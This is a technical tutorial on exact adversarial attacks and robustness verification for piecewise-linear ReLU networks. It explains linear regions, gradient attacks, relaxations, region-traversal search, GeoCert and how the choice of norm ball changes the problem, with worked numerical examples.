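# Exact local adversarial attacks on piecewise-linear neural networks: finding the largest and smallest outputs within a perturbation region

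## ReLU networks, perturbation sets and the search for extreme outputs

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image or the fields of a loan application, into one or more output numbers. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can alter those numbers a lot, and researchers call the resulting inputs adversarial examples. Most methods for finding them follow the slope of the output uphill until they can climb no further, which leaves open whether a worse input exists nearby. This question can be answered exactly for piecewise-linear networks, a very common family. These networks divide the space of inputs into many flat-sided regions, and on each region the output is a linear function, which is easy to maximise. A search that accounts for every region near a given input therefore returns the largest and smallest outputs there, with a proof that nothing more extreme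 exists.

### From the formula to linear regions

The main example of the family is the ReLU network. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, takes a number z and outputs max(0, z), so it passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with one hidden layer of M such units and a single output computes

f(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_M·max(0, w_M·x + b_M) + c

The input vector is x, unit m has a weight vector w_m and a bias b_m, and v and c combine the units into the output. Training sets w_m, b_m, v and c, which stay fixed during an attack. A unit is on when w_m·x + b_m is positive and off when it is negative. At exactly zero, both cases give the same output.

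The network is nonlinear only because which units are on depends on the input. Once we fix which units are on, each of them contributes v_m(w_m·x + b_m) and the others contribute nothing, so the output is a sum of linear terms (strictly "affine", because of the constants). Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, do this by setting the weights and biases of the off units to zero and deleting the ReLU. The list of units that are on and off for a given input is its activation pattern, and a linear region is the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern. Each unit constrains the region with one linear inequality, so the region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents.

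Some conceivable patterns never occur. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, give an example with two inputs and three units, whose arguments are 2.3x₁ − 1.9x₂ + 0.6, −0.9x₁ − 0.7x₂ + 4.8 and 3x₂ − 5. Three units allow eight patterns, but the three lines where the arguments equal zero cut the plane into only seven pieces. The missing pattern has every unit off. The third unit is off only when x₂ ≤ 5/3, and the first is then off only when x₁ is below about 1.12. At all such points the second unit's argument is at least 2.6, so that unit is on. The gap is much larger with more units. Xu and colleagues trained a network with 20 units on two inputs and counted 91 regions in the square they studied, compared with more than a million conceivable patterns.

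Deeper networks work the same way, layer by layer. Inside one region of the first layer, the second layer receives a linear function of x, so its units cut that region with straight boundaries. These boundaries bend where they pass into a neighbouring region, but the output stays continuous. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. Huchette and colleagues describe a network with four units per layer that divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 4^L regions after L layers.

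A network with one input and three units is small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = 5·max(0, x) − 10·max(0, x − 1) + 6·max(0, x − 2)

Between x = 0 and x = 6, the network has three linear regions. Its output is 5x up to x = 1, then 10 − 5x up to x = 2, then x − 2. The output therefore rises steeply to 5 at x = 1, falls just as steeply to 0 at x = 2, and then climbs gradually to 4 at x = 6.

### The perturbation set and two questions about it

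The perturbation set B contains the inputs that the attacker may choose. It is usually a norm ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of the original input x₀. Under the L∞ norm, no coordinate may change by more than ε, so the ball is a box. The L₁ norm limits the sum of the absolute changes, and the L₂ norm limits straight-line distance. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) also restricts the ball to valid inputs, which rules out a pixel value of 1.05, for example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

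One standard problem is to find the output range for a fixed B, which is the interval from the minimum to the maximum of f(x) over all x in B. f must therefore output a single number. In regression that number is the prediction. A classifier computes a score for each class, and the useful number is a margin, which is another class's score minus the true class's score. The prediction changes when a margin becomes positive, so the maximum is what matters for a classifier. (Some papers reverse the sign and look for a minimum.) In the three-unit example, the original input x₀ = 3 has output 1, and a radius of 3 gives B = [0, 6] and an output range of [0, 5].

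The other question is what smallest change to the input causes a given amount of damage. The minimum distortion is the distance from x₀ to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) define it for the L∞ norm in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* and call it "pointwise robustness". Suppose the example network's decision flips once its output reaches 3. As x increases from x₀ = 3, the output reaches 3 at x = 5, a distance of 2. As x decreases from x₀, the output first falls, then rises to 3 at x = 1.4, a distance of 1.6. The minimum distortion is therefore 1.6.

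A method that answers the first question can answer the second by binary search, because enlarging B can only add adversarial examples. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this with an exact solver in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They started with an interval from zero to the distance of a known adversarial example, then repeatedly tested a radius inside the interval and narrowed it until it was shorter than 0.001.

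Both questions concern one input at a time. To evaluate a whole classifier, Tjeng and colleagues use the adversarial error, which is the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies either as given or after some allowed perturbation.

### Linear programs

Inside one linear region, finding the largest output is a linear program, which means maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The inequalities enclose a polytope, and if it is bounded and non-empty, the function reaches its maximum at one of the corners. Most importantly, a linear program comes with its own proof of optimality. For example, suppose we maximise x + y subject to x + 2y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 4. The point x = y = 4/3 satisfies both constraints and gives 8/3. Adding the two constraints and dividing by three gives x + y ≤ 8/3, so no permitted point gives a larger value. By duality, whenever a linear program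 has an optimum, some weighting of its constraints proves it in this way. Solvers find the point and the weights together, efficiently even with thousands of variables.

### Gradient attacks

Attackers rarely go to this trouble, because following the slope is so cheap. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, then moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

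x′ = x₀ + ε·sign(∇loss(x₀))

For a linear function on a box, this is the best possible move, because each coordinate contributes separately and moves as far as the box allows. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the method is therefore exact for logistic regression. In their test on handwritten 3s and 7s, it raised a logistic regression model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. The same reasoning applies to a scalar output of a ReLU network if the whole box lies inside one linear region. If the box spans several regions, the gradient at x₀ describes the output only in the region containing x₀.

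Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and measures the slope afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For a box it runs as follows:

1. Pick a starting point uniformly at random in B.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, or of the output under attack, at the current point.
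3. Move every coordinate by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project back into B: any coordinate that has left the box returns to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the value stops rising, then start again from a new random point and keep the best result of all the runs.

In the three-unit example, a run that starts at x₀ = 3, where the slope is +1, moves right and stops at x = 6 with an output of 4, missing the peak at x = 1. Random starts help because one in three lands between 0 and 2, where small enough steps lead close to the peak. Ten random starts miss it less than 2% of the time. But this example has one input and a wide peak. A small greyscale image has hundreds of pixels, and the starting points that lead to the true maximum may fill only a minute fraction of the box.

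Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient methods would not find much better maxima. They conceded that much larger isolated maxima might exist, which no number of restarts can rule out.

### Attack, relaxation and exact search

An attack returns an input in B and the network's output at that input. Running the network on the input confirms the value, so the true maximum over B is at least that large, but the attack doesn't show how much larger it might be.

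A relaxation approaches from the other side. It replaces the problem with an easier one whose permitted points include all the true ones, so the easier problem's maximum cannot be lower than the real one. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gives the usual relaxation of a ReLU. Suppose a unit's argument z lies between l and u over the perturbation set. If l and u have the same sign, the unit is always on or always off and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u positive, the unit is unstable, and Ehlers lets its output h be any number that satisfies

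h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. Relaxing every unstable unit this way turns the whole network into one linear program. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) applies the same triangle to classifiers. If none of the relaxed outputs score another class higher, no adversarial example exists in the ball. If one does, there may still be no adversarial example, because that output may not correspond to any real input.

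For the example network on [0, 6], the relaxed maximum is 9. The error comes from the third unit, which is off at x = 1, although the triangle allows it an output of 2/3. Multiplied by the weight of 6, this output adds 4 to the true value of 5. Together, a single PGD run from x₀ and the relaxation bound the maximum between 4 and 9. These bounds prove that the output never exceeds 10 and that it can exceed 3, but they don't determine whether it can exceed 6.

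Exact search makes the two numbers equal. One way is to solve a linear program in each of the three regions, which gives maxima of 5, 5 and 4. Another is to split on the third unit. When it is off, x is at most 2 and the relaxed maximum drops to 5, which the network attains at x = 1. When it is on, the output is x − 2 and cannot exceed 4. Both methods give a maximum of 5. Numerical methods usually accept a small tolerance. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) requires an interval that contains every output and whose ends lie within δ of the true extremes. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) stops when its upper and lower bounds on the optimum are close enough.

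The same division applies to estimates of the adversarial error. An attack can only undercount the vulnerable inputs, a relaxation can only overcount them, and exact search counts them correctly if it finishes. Tjeng and colleagues call exact methods "complete" verifiers and those that use only relaxation "incomplete" verifiers. They note that a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some inputs undecided.

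### Where the methods came from

In 2016, Bastani and colleagues solved a linear program over only the linear region containing x₀, so they could miss a nearer adversarial example in another region. Exact methods for networks of useful size arrived in 2017. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs directly. It proved properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The same year, Ehlers combined linear programming with a solver for logical formulas, while Dutta and colleagues and Tjeng and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, which represents a unit's on/off state with a variable that must be 0 or 1. Since then, fast relaxations that pass bounds through the network layer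 by layer have become central. Tools built on them have won every recent edition of the field's annual competition, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026).

Most of this work set out to prove or refute a stated property, such as "no input in this box changes the label". Xu and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, wanted the extreme values themselves. They defined the "local adversarial attack" on a regression network as the search for the largest change in output that any permitted input can cause, and observed that this requires both ends of the output range:

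max |f(x) − f(x₀)| = the larger of (max f(x) − f(x₀)) and (f(x₀) − min f(x)), for x in B

In the three-unit example the two terms are 4 and 1, so the worst change is the rise to the peak at x = 1. Xu and colleagues find the largest and smallest outputs by region traversal. They visit every linear region that meets B, solve a small optimisation problem in each, and keep the extremes.

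## Searching every linear region: algorithm and proof

Region traversal begins in the linear region around a chosen input and moves outwards, one neighbouring region at a time, until it has covered every region that meets the perturbation set B. A network with two inputs and three units is big enough to show each step:

f(x) = 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂) + 3·max(0, −x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Let B be the box in which x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. A PGD run from (0, 0.5) stops at the corner (1, 1), where the output is 4. The maximum over B is 4.5, at the opposite corner, (−1, −1).

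### The linear function on each region

We can write an activation pattern as a string of bits, 1 for on and 0 for off, so that 101 means that units 1 and 3 are on and unit 2 is off. Given a pattern, Xu and colleagues compute the region's linear function layer by layer. Let W_l and b_l be the weights and biases of layer l, and let D_l be a diagonal matrix with the layer's bits on its diagonal. Multiplying by D_l replaces the rows that belong to off units with zeros. Inside the region, the arguments of layer l's units are A_l·x + a_l, where

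A₁ = W₁,  a₁ = b₁

A₂ = W₂D₁A₁,  a₂ = W₂D₁a₁ + b₂

A₃ = W₃D₂A₂,  a₃ = W₃D₂a₂ + b₃

and so on. After the last hidden layer, the same step with the output weights gives the network's linear function on the region. The recursion also supplies the region's walls. For each unit, the matching row of A_l·x + a_l must be at least zero if the unit's bit is 1 and at most zero if it is 0. Both cases include zero, so neighbouring regions share their boundary.

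In the example, the rows of W₁ are (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the output weights are 2, 3 and −1. Pattern 101 keeps the first and third rows, which gives 2·(1, 1) − (1, −1) = (1, 3), so f(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ there. Six of the eight conceivable patterns occur. In the other two, units 1 and 2 are both on, which would require x₁ + x₂ to be both at least 0 and at most −0.5.

| Pattern | Region within the box | f(x) | Maximum | Minimum |
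|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ | 4 at (1, 1) | 0 where x₁ + x₂ = 0 |
| 101 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₁ + 3x₂ | 4 at (1, 1) | −2 at (1, −1) |
| 000 | −0.5 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | −0.5 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₂ − x₁ | 0 where x₁ = x₂ | −2 at (1, −1) |
| 010 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ −0.5, x₁ ≤ x₂ | −3x₁ − 3x₂ − 1.5 | 4.5 at (−1, −1) | 0 where x₁ + x₂ = −0.5 |
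| 011 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ −0.5, x₁ ≥ x₂ | −4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1.5 | 4.5 at (−1, −1) | −1.5 at (0.5, −1) |

The output range is therefore [−2, 4.5]. Each of these extremes appears twice because it lies at a point that two regions share.

### The queue and the emptiness test

Nobody hands the search a list of the patterns that occur, so it has to discover them. For a network with one hidden layer, it runs as follows:

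1. Run the network at a starting point in B and put its activation pattern in a queue.
2. Take the pattern at the front of the queue. Find the largest and smallest values of its linear function on the part of its region inside B, and keep them if they beat the best so far.
3. Flip each bit of the pattern in turn. For every new pattern that results, test whether its region meets B.
4. Add the patterns that pass to the back of the queue, and remember all the tested patterns so as not to test them again.
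5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

This order of visiting is called breadth-first search. If B is a box, the test in step 3 is a linear program. One way to set it up is to find the point that minimises the largest violation of any inequality. If that point still violates an inequality, the region is empty, and duality again gives a proof. For pattern 110, the inequalities include x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and −x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0. Adding them gives −0.5 ≥ 0, which is impossible.

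Suppose the search starts at (0, 0.5), where the pattern is 100. Flipping each bit produces 000 and 101, which pass, and 110, which fails. The search takes 000 next and adds 010 and 001 to the queue. The only new pattern from 101 is 111, which fails for the same reason as 110. The search then adds 011 from 010, and the last two patterns in the queue produce no new ones. In total, the search makes seven emptiness tests and solves twelve optimisation problems, two for each of the six regions.

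Many units never need flipping because their hyperplanes (the sets where their arguments are zero) don't intersect B, so they are always on or always off there. Xu and colleagues find these units before the search starts by solving two small linear programs for each hyperplane. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) describes a method that takes less computation when B is a box. On a box, w·x + b is largest when each coordinate is at its upper limit if its weight is positive and at its lower limit if its weight is negative. Reversing these choices gives the smallest value. If zero is not between the two values, the hyperplane doesn't intersect the box.

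In the example, the three arguments have ranges of [−2, 2], [−2.5, 1.5] and [−2, 2], so every hyperplane crosses the box. On a smaller box, where both inputs lie between 0.1 and 0.5, the ranges are [0.2, 1], [−1.5, −0.7] and [−0.4, 0.4], so only unit 3 is unstable and the search considers two patterns.

### Why no region is missed

The search moves by flipping one bit at a time, so we need to know that a chain of single flips connects all the regions that meet B. Let R be a region the search has visited, and let S be any other region that meets B. Pick a point p in B ∩ R and a point q in B ∩ S, and draw the segment from p to q. The whole segment lies inside B because B is convex.

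Suppose the two patterns differ in K bits. For every other unit, p and q satisfy the same linear inequality, so all the points between them do too. The arguments of the K differing units each cross zero along the segment. At the first point where one of these K arguments is zero, the flipped inequality for that unit holds, and so do all of R's other inequalities. The pattern with this one bit flipped therefore has a non-empty region inside B, and the search must have queued it. This pattern differs from S's in only K − 1 bits, so repeating the step from the new point reaches S after at most K flips.

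Xu and colleagues prove the same thing by contradiction. If all K flips led to empty regions, all K inequalities could be dropped without enlarging R, so R would also have to contain S, which is a contradiction.

The segment from (0, 0.5) to (0, −1) shows what happens at a corner. It runs from pattern 100 to pattern 011, so all three bits change. At the origin, the arguments of units 1 and 3 reach zero together. Flipping either bit gives a region that contains the origin, so the search can go through 000 or 101. Both lead to 001, and unit 2 then switches on at (0, −0.5), giving 011.

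The argument fails if B is in two pieces. Let B consist of the small squares [0.8, 1] × [0.8, 1] and [−1, −0.8] × [−1, −0.8]. A search that starts in the upper square finds regions 100 and 101, but no further flip leads to a region that meets either square, so it stops and reports a maximum of 4. The lower square contains the output 4.5. If B were connected but not convex, its regions would still be linked, but the optimisation inside a region might no longer be convex, and a solver could then miss the maximum or minimum. Xu and colleagues state their result for any closed convex set, which includes L₁ and L₂ balls as well as boxes.

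### Duplicate and touching boundaries

The emptiness test accepts a region that meets B only along a line or at a single point. The outputs computed there are correct because f is continuous, but visiting such regions can waste time. For example, if both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 touches the box only at the corner (0, 0). The search still treats unit 1 as unstable and visits regions 000 and 001, which meet the box only at that corner.

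Units with the same boundary cause more trouble. Suppose the network has a fourth unit with the argument 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is zero on the same line as unit 1's. Crossing the line switches both units at once, but the search flips one bit at a time. A pattern with one of them on and the other off holds only on the line itself. If the test accepts flat regions, the search can step onto the line and off again on the other side, but k units with the same boundary create 2^k − 2 flat regions between two regions that have an interior, or 1,022 for ten units. If the test requires an interior, it rejects all the flat regions and the search never crosses the line. Finding these units beforehand and flipping them together avoids both problems.

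Vincent and Schwager (2020) report in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* that units with equivalent constraints are "not uncommon", although Jordan and colleagues prove that for almost all choices of weights, crossing from one region to the next flips exactly one unit. The proof does not rule out exceptions in trained networks, because their weights are not a random draw.

### Deep networks

With more than one hidden layer, flipping a bit in an early layer changes A_l and a_l for all the layers after it. This gives the later inequalities new coefficients, so the two regions no longer differ only in the direction of one inequality. Xu and colleagues avoid this by nesting one search inside another. The outer search goes through the regions of the first layer. Within each region, the second layer's boundaries are flat, and an inner search goes through the pieces they form. Within each piece,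 another search does the same for the third layer, and so on. At every level, the search first screens out the hyperplanes that don't intersect the current piece of B.

The example shows this if we feed f(x) into one more unit, with the argument f(x) − 1. The unit's boundary is 2x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 in region 100 and x₁ + 3x₂ = 1 in region 101. These lines meet at (0.25, 0.25), on the border between the two regions, where the boundary bends. The new unit also cuts regions 010 and 011. In 000 and 001 its argument never rises above −1, so the screening removes the unit there. The deeper network therefore has ten regions in the box, out of sixteen conceivable patterns. Xu and colleagues give a larger example, with 10 units in the first layer and 5 in the second. The first layer makes 20 regions in their square, and the second divides these into 41, compared with 32,768 conceivable patterns.

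The proof carries over because each inner search is a one-layer search on a convex set, the part of B inside one region of the previous layers. If B were not convex, this part could even be disconnected, and the inner search would explore only one of its pieces.

### The cost

In the worst case, a one-layer search with M units tests all 2^M patterns, and each test is a linear program with M inequalities. Memory can grow at the same rate, because the search stores every pattern it has tested. Pre-screening reduces the worst case to 2^|T| patterns, where T is the set of hyperplanes that cross B, because only the bits of the corresponding units can change. For a network with 1,000 units, 15 of them unstable, the worst case is 32,768 patterns instead of about 10^301.

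The search often does much better than 2^|T| when there are few inputs. It tests only patterns that are one flip away from a non-empty region, so N regions lead to at most N·|T| tests. There is also a classical limit on N, which Jordan and colleagues use in one of their proofs. In a space with n dimensions, m hyperplanes make at most

1 + C(m, 1) + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k hyperplanes out of m. Twenty units on two inputs can make no more than 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions, so a search needs at most 4,220 tests instead of 2^20.

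This saving disappears as the number of inputs grows. Once there are at least as many inputs as hyperplanes, the sum is exactly 2^m, and the geometry no longer rules out any pattern. This is the case for an image classifier with 784 input pixels unless more than 784 of its units are unstable. The traversal also visits every region, whereas branch and bound skips regions that its bounds show cannot improve on the best output found so far.

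### Reachable polyhedral marching

Several other algorithms search from one linear region to its neighbours, and *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists some of them. The closest forerunner of Xu and colleagues' method is reachable polyhedral marching. Vincent and Schwager developed it for robots that use neural networks to perceive or steer, to find every output that a set of inputs can produce. Their algorithm lists all the regions in the input set with their linear functions, which directly gives the output range.

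The algorithm finds a region's neighbours by finding its faces. For each inequality, it solves a linear program to test whether any point can violate that inequality while satisfying all the others. If no point can, the inequality is redundant and there is no face to cross. A quicker check with a bounding box first identifies about 90% of the redundant inequalities, so most of them need no linear program. Duplicate inequalities must be removed first, because each copy makes the other look redundant and the algorithm would miss the face.

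The algorithm crosses a face directly into the next region of the full network, without nested searches, so it must determine which units in later layers switch at the same time. In most cases this follows from continuity, because an argument that is not zero on the shared face keeps its sign just beyond it. The difficult units are those whose argument is zero on the whole face, and for some of them it is zero throughout the current region. This happens in the example if the extra unit's argument is f(x) instead of f(x) − 1. The argument is then zero everywhere in region 000, where the unit is off, and moving into region 100 switches on unit 1 and the extra unit together.

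The 2020 rule flips all these difficult units, except that it turns a unit off if its argument is zero throughout the new region. In the example, this is right for the move from 000 to 100 but wrong for the move from 000 to 001. In the second move, the extra unit's argument becomes x₂ − x₁, which is negative, yet the rule switches the unit on. The extended version of *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, by Vincent and Schwager (2022), handles both moves by setting each difficult unit so that its inequality holds on the new region's side of the face. It also adds a formal proof that this rule is correct.

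When the algorithm finishes, it is guaranteed to have listed every region. It can also stop early with a definite answer if it finds a region that contains an unsafe input. Methods that propagate the whole input set through the network one layer at a time produce no answer until they reach the last layer.

### Searching outwards for the nearest decision boundary

Jordan and colleagues use the same map of regions to find the minimum distortion. Their algorithm, GeoCert, keeps a list of faces sorted by their distance from the original input x₀. Some of these faces separate neighboring regions, and others are pieces of the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. At each step GeoCert removes the nearest face from the list. If that face is a piece of the decision boundary, its distance is the minimum distortion and the search ends. Otherwise GeoCert adds the faces of the region on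 the other side to the list.

Suppose the example network's decision flips when its output reaches 2.5, and take x₀ = (0, 0.5), where the output is 1. All distances are L∞ distances from x₀. Region 100 has two ordinary faces at distance 0.25 and a piece of the decision boundary at 0.375. GeoCert crosses the two nearer faces into regions 000 and 101, where all the new faces are at least 0.5 away. The nearest remaining face is now the decision boundary, so the minimum distortion is 0.375, and GeoCert finds it without entering the other three regions.

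The distance to the face at the front of the list is always a proven lower bound on the answer, and it never decreases. After one step in the example, GeoCert has proved that no change smaller than 0.25 flips the decision. The guarantee holds for every L_p norm with p ≥ 1. It relies on a theorem that neighboring regions of a ReLU network meet along whole faces, never along only part of a larger face. Xu and colleagues solve the same problem with their ordinary queue and a box around x₀ that shrinks each time they find a nearer adversarial example.

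With distance alone as the guide, GeoCert must examine every region that comes closer to x₀ than the decision boundary does. A bound on how steep the network can be lets it skip some of them. Let g_j(y) be the predicted class's lead over class j at the point y, and let L_j be an upper limit on how fast that lead can change per unit of distance. GeoCert then sorts faces by the smallest value on the face of

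‖x₀ − y‖ + min over j of g_j(y)/L_j

The second term is a lower bound on the remaining distance from y to the decision boundary. In the example, the lead is 2.5 − f(y), which changes by at most 6 per unit of L∞ distance. The two ordinary faces of region 100 now score 0.67 and 0.5, while the decision boundary still scores 0.375, so the search ends in its first region.

### Checking a few neighbours

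Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, start from the region that contains x₀ and compute the distances from x₀ to the region's boundary and to the decision boundary of the region's linear function. If the decision boundary is nearer, its distance is exactly the minimum distortion. If the region's boundary is nearer, its distance is only a lower bound, since the network may change its decision just beyond it. In the example, the region's boundary is at distance 0.25 and the decision boundary is at 0.375, so the minimum distortion is at least 0.25.

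They then improve the bound by crossing the nearest hyperplane, solving the same problem in the next region and adding that region's hyperplanes to the list. Once the best adversarial example found is closer than the next hyperplane, it is optimal. This amounts to GeoCert stopped after at most five neighbouring regions. In the example, two neighbours are enough to prove 0.375. On real classifiers, they often reach the limit before they can prove optimality. For one network trained on handwritten digits, checking neighbours raised the average lower bound on the L₂ distance from 0.22 to 0.29, while a relaxation method proved 0.69.

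How often the exact answer can be obtained depends heavily on training. With normally trained networks, Croce and colleagues obtained it for at most 1.12% of test inputs, and for none with convolutional networks. They then trained networks with a penalty that pushes both region boundaries and decision boundaries away from the training inputs. The share rose from 1.12% to 99.97% for a fully connected classifier of German traffic signs, but only from 0.02% to 0.20% for a network of the same design trained on handwritten digits.

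### What the proofs leave open about running time

All of the exact searches finish because the number of patterns is finite. Their running time depends mostly on how many regions surround a given input of a given trained network, and the proofs do not establish that number.

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that a region has on average at most 2d neighbours, where d is the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network is. They also show that any two regions are connected by a path that crosses at most (m + 1)^L faces, where m is the width of the widest layer and L is the number of hidden layers. Both results hold for almost all weights. (The three-unit example violates their assumptions because units 1 and 2 have parallel boundaries, but its average of 2.3 neighbours is still below the limit of 4.) In a network with 784 inputs,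 a region therefore has at most 1,568 neighbours on average, which is manageable. The number of regions is the obstacle, and Gaines and Bi call computing the full map of regions intractable for most networks.

Vincent and Schwager report that an input set can contain 100,000 to a million regions even when the network has only a few hundred units, and that no known method estimates the number accurately without listing the regions. One of their networks, a model of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, has just two inputs but 93,298 regions, which took 44 hours to list.

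If GeoCert runs out of time, it still gives a valid lower bound on the minimum distortion. A search for the largest output that runs out of time gives only the best value found so far, which, like the result of a gradient attack, may be below the true maximum. In the three-unit example, a search that stopped after its first three regions would return a maximum of 4.

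## How perturbation sets and output types change the problem

Inside one linear region, the network is a linear function, and a list of linear inequalities defines the region. The perturbation set and the output type determine the rest of the problem. If the perturbation set is a box and the output is a single number, each region requires only linear programs. Other choices add variables, introduce a curved constraint, or split the search into many separate searches.

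### Boxes, balls and per-feature limits

Let δ_j be the change in feature j, so that x = x₀ + δ. The most flexible of the common perturbation sets gives each δ_j its own limit. A lender testing a credit model might let stated income vary by up to 5% and keep the applicant's age fixed. An L∞ ball is the special case in which every feature has the same limit, ε.

Fixing features also shortens the search. If only two features can vary, the perturbation set is two-dimensional, so the earlier limit of 211 regions for 20 first-layer units applies however many inputs the network has.

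The L₁ ball also has flat faces, but there are 2^n of them for n features, one for each combination of signs. For a 784-pixel image, that is about 10^236 inequalities. The standard remedy is to add a variable t_j for each feature j, require t_j to be at least the absolute change in that feature, and limit the sum of these variables. This needs no extra 0/1 variables, and Tjeng and colleagues measure L₁ distance the same way.

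The L₂ ball has a curved surface, which no finite list of linear inequalities can describe. Maximising a linear function over the ball's overlap with a region is a second-order cone program, which allows linear constraints and limits on the Euclidean length of a vector. The problem is convex, so a solver can still find the true optimum and prove that it is optimal, up to a numerical tolerance.

| Perturbation set | Constraints added to each region | Problem in each region |
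|---|---|---|
| Per-feature limits | l_j ≤ x_j ≤ u_j | Linear program |
| L∞ ball | −ε ≤ δ_j ≤ ε | Linear program |
| L₁ ball | −t_j ≤ δ_j ≤ t_j, t₁ + … + t_n ≤ ε | Linear program with n extra variables |
| L₂ ball | δ₁² + … + δ_n² ≤ ε² | Second-order cone program |

### Which units can switch inside a ball

The quick test for hyperplanes that miss a box has a counterpart for every norm ball. Split the unit's argument into its value at x₀ and the change:

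w·x + b = (w·x₀ + b) + w·δ

Hölder's inequality bounds the second term: |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q·‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and ‖·‖_q is called the dual norm of ‖·‖_p. For an L∞ ball, the dual norm is the L₁ norm of the weights (the sum of their absolute values). For an L₂ ball it is the L₂ norm, and for an L₁ ball it is the largest absolute weight. Some permitted δ always reaches the bound. On an L∞ ball, this δ moves each feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. On an L₂ ball it points along w, and on an L₁ ball it changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight.

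Over the ball, the argument therefore takes every value between w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖_q and w·x₀ + b + ε‖w‖_q. The hyperplane crosses or touches the ball exactly when zero is in this interval:

|w·x₀ + b| ≤ ε‖w‖_q

Dividing by ‖w‖_q gives the distance from x₀ to the hyperplane, the form Croce and colleagues prove. In the two-input example network from the previous section, unit 2 has the argument −x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, so its hyperplane is 0.25 from the origin in L∞, 0.35 in L₂ and 0.5 in L₁. With a radius of 0.3, the unit is unstable on the L∞ box but always off on the L₂ and L₁ balls.

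The differences are much larger with many inputs. If a unit has 784 weights of size 0.05 and ε is 0.1, its weighted sum can change by up to 3.92 on the L∞ ball, 0.14 on the L₂ ball and only 0.005 on the L₁ ball. The same ε therefore allows a far weaker attack in L₁ than in L∞. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked a two-layer digit classifier with 1,024 units per layer. Their adversarial examples lay at average distances of 0.13 in L∞, 1.9 in L₂ and 17.3 in L₁.

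For a unit in a deeper layer, the test uses the linear function that gives the unit's argument inside the current region. The test covers the whole ball, not just the part inside the region, so it may keep a unit that cannot switch within that part. This takes extra time but cannot make the answer wrong.

Weng and colleagues extend the formula to a whole network. They enclose the graph of each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines:

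u·z/(u − l) ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The network's output then lies between two linear functions of the input, and the dual norm gives their maximum and minimum over the ball without a solver. For the example network on the L₂ ball of radius 1 around the origin, the resulting upper bound on the output is 3.49, while the true maximum is 2.83.

### The example network on three unit balls

The box in the previous section was the L∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin. Replacing it with the other two balls gives these results:

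| Ball of radius 1 | Maximum | Where | Minimum | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 4.5 | (−1, −1) | −2 | (1, −1) |
| L₂ | 2.83 | (0.71, 0.71) | −1.41 | (0.71, −0.71) |
| L₁ | 2 | from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) | −1 | from (0.5, −0.5) to (0.25, −0.75) |

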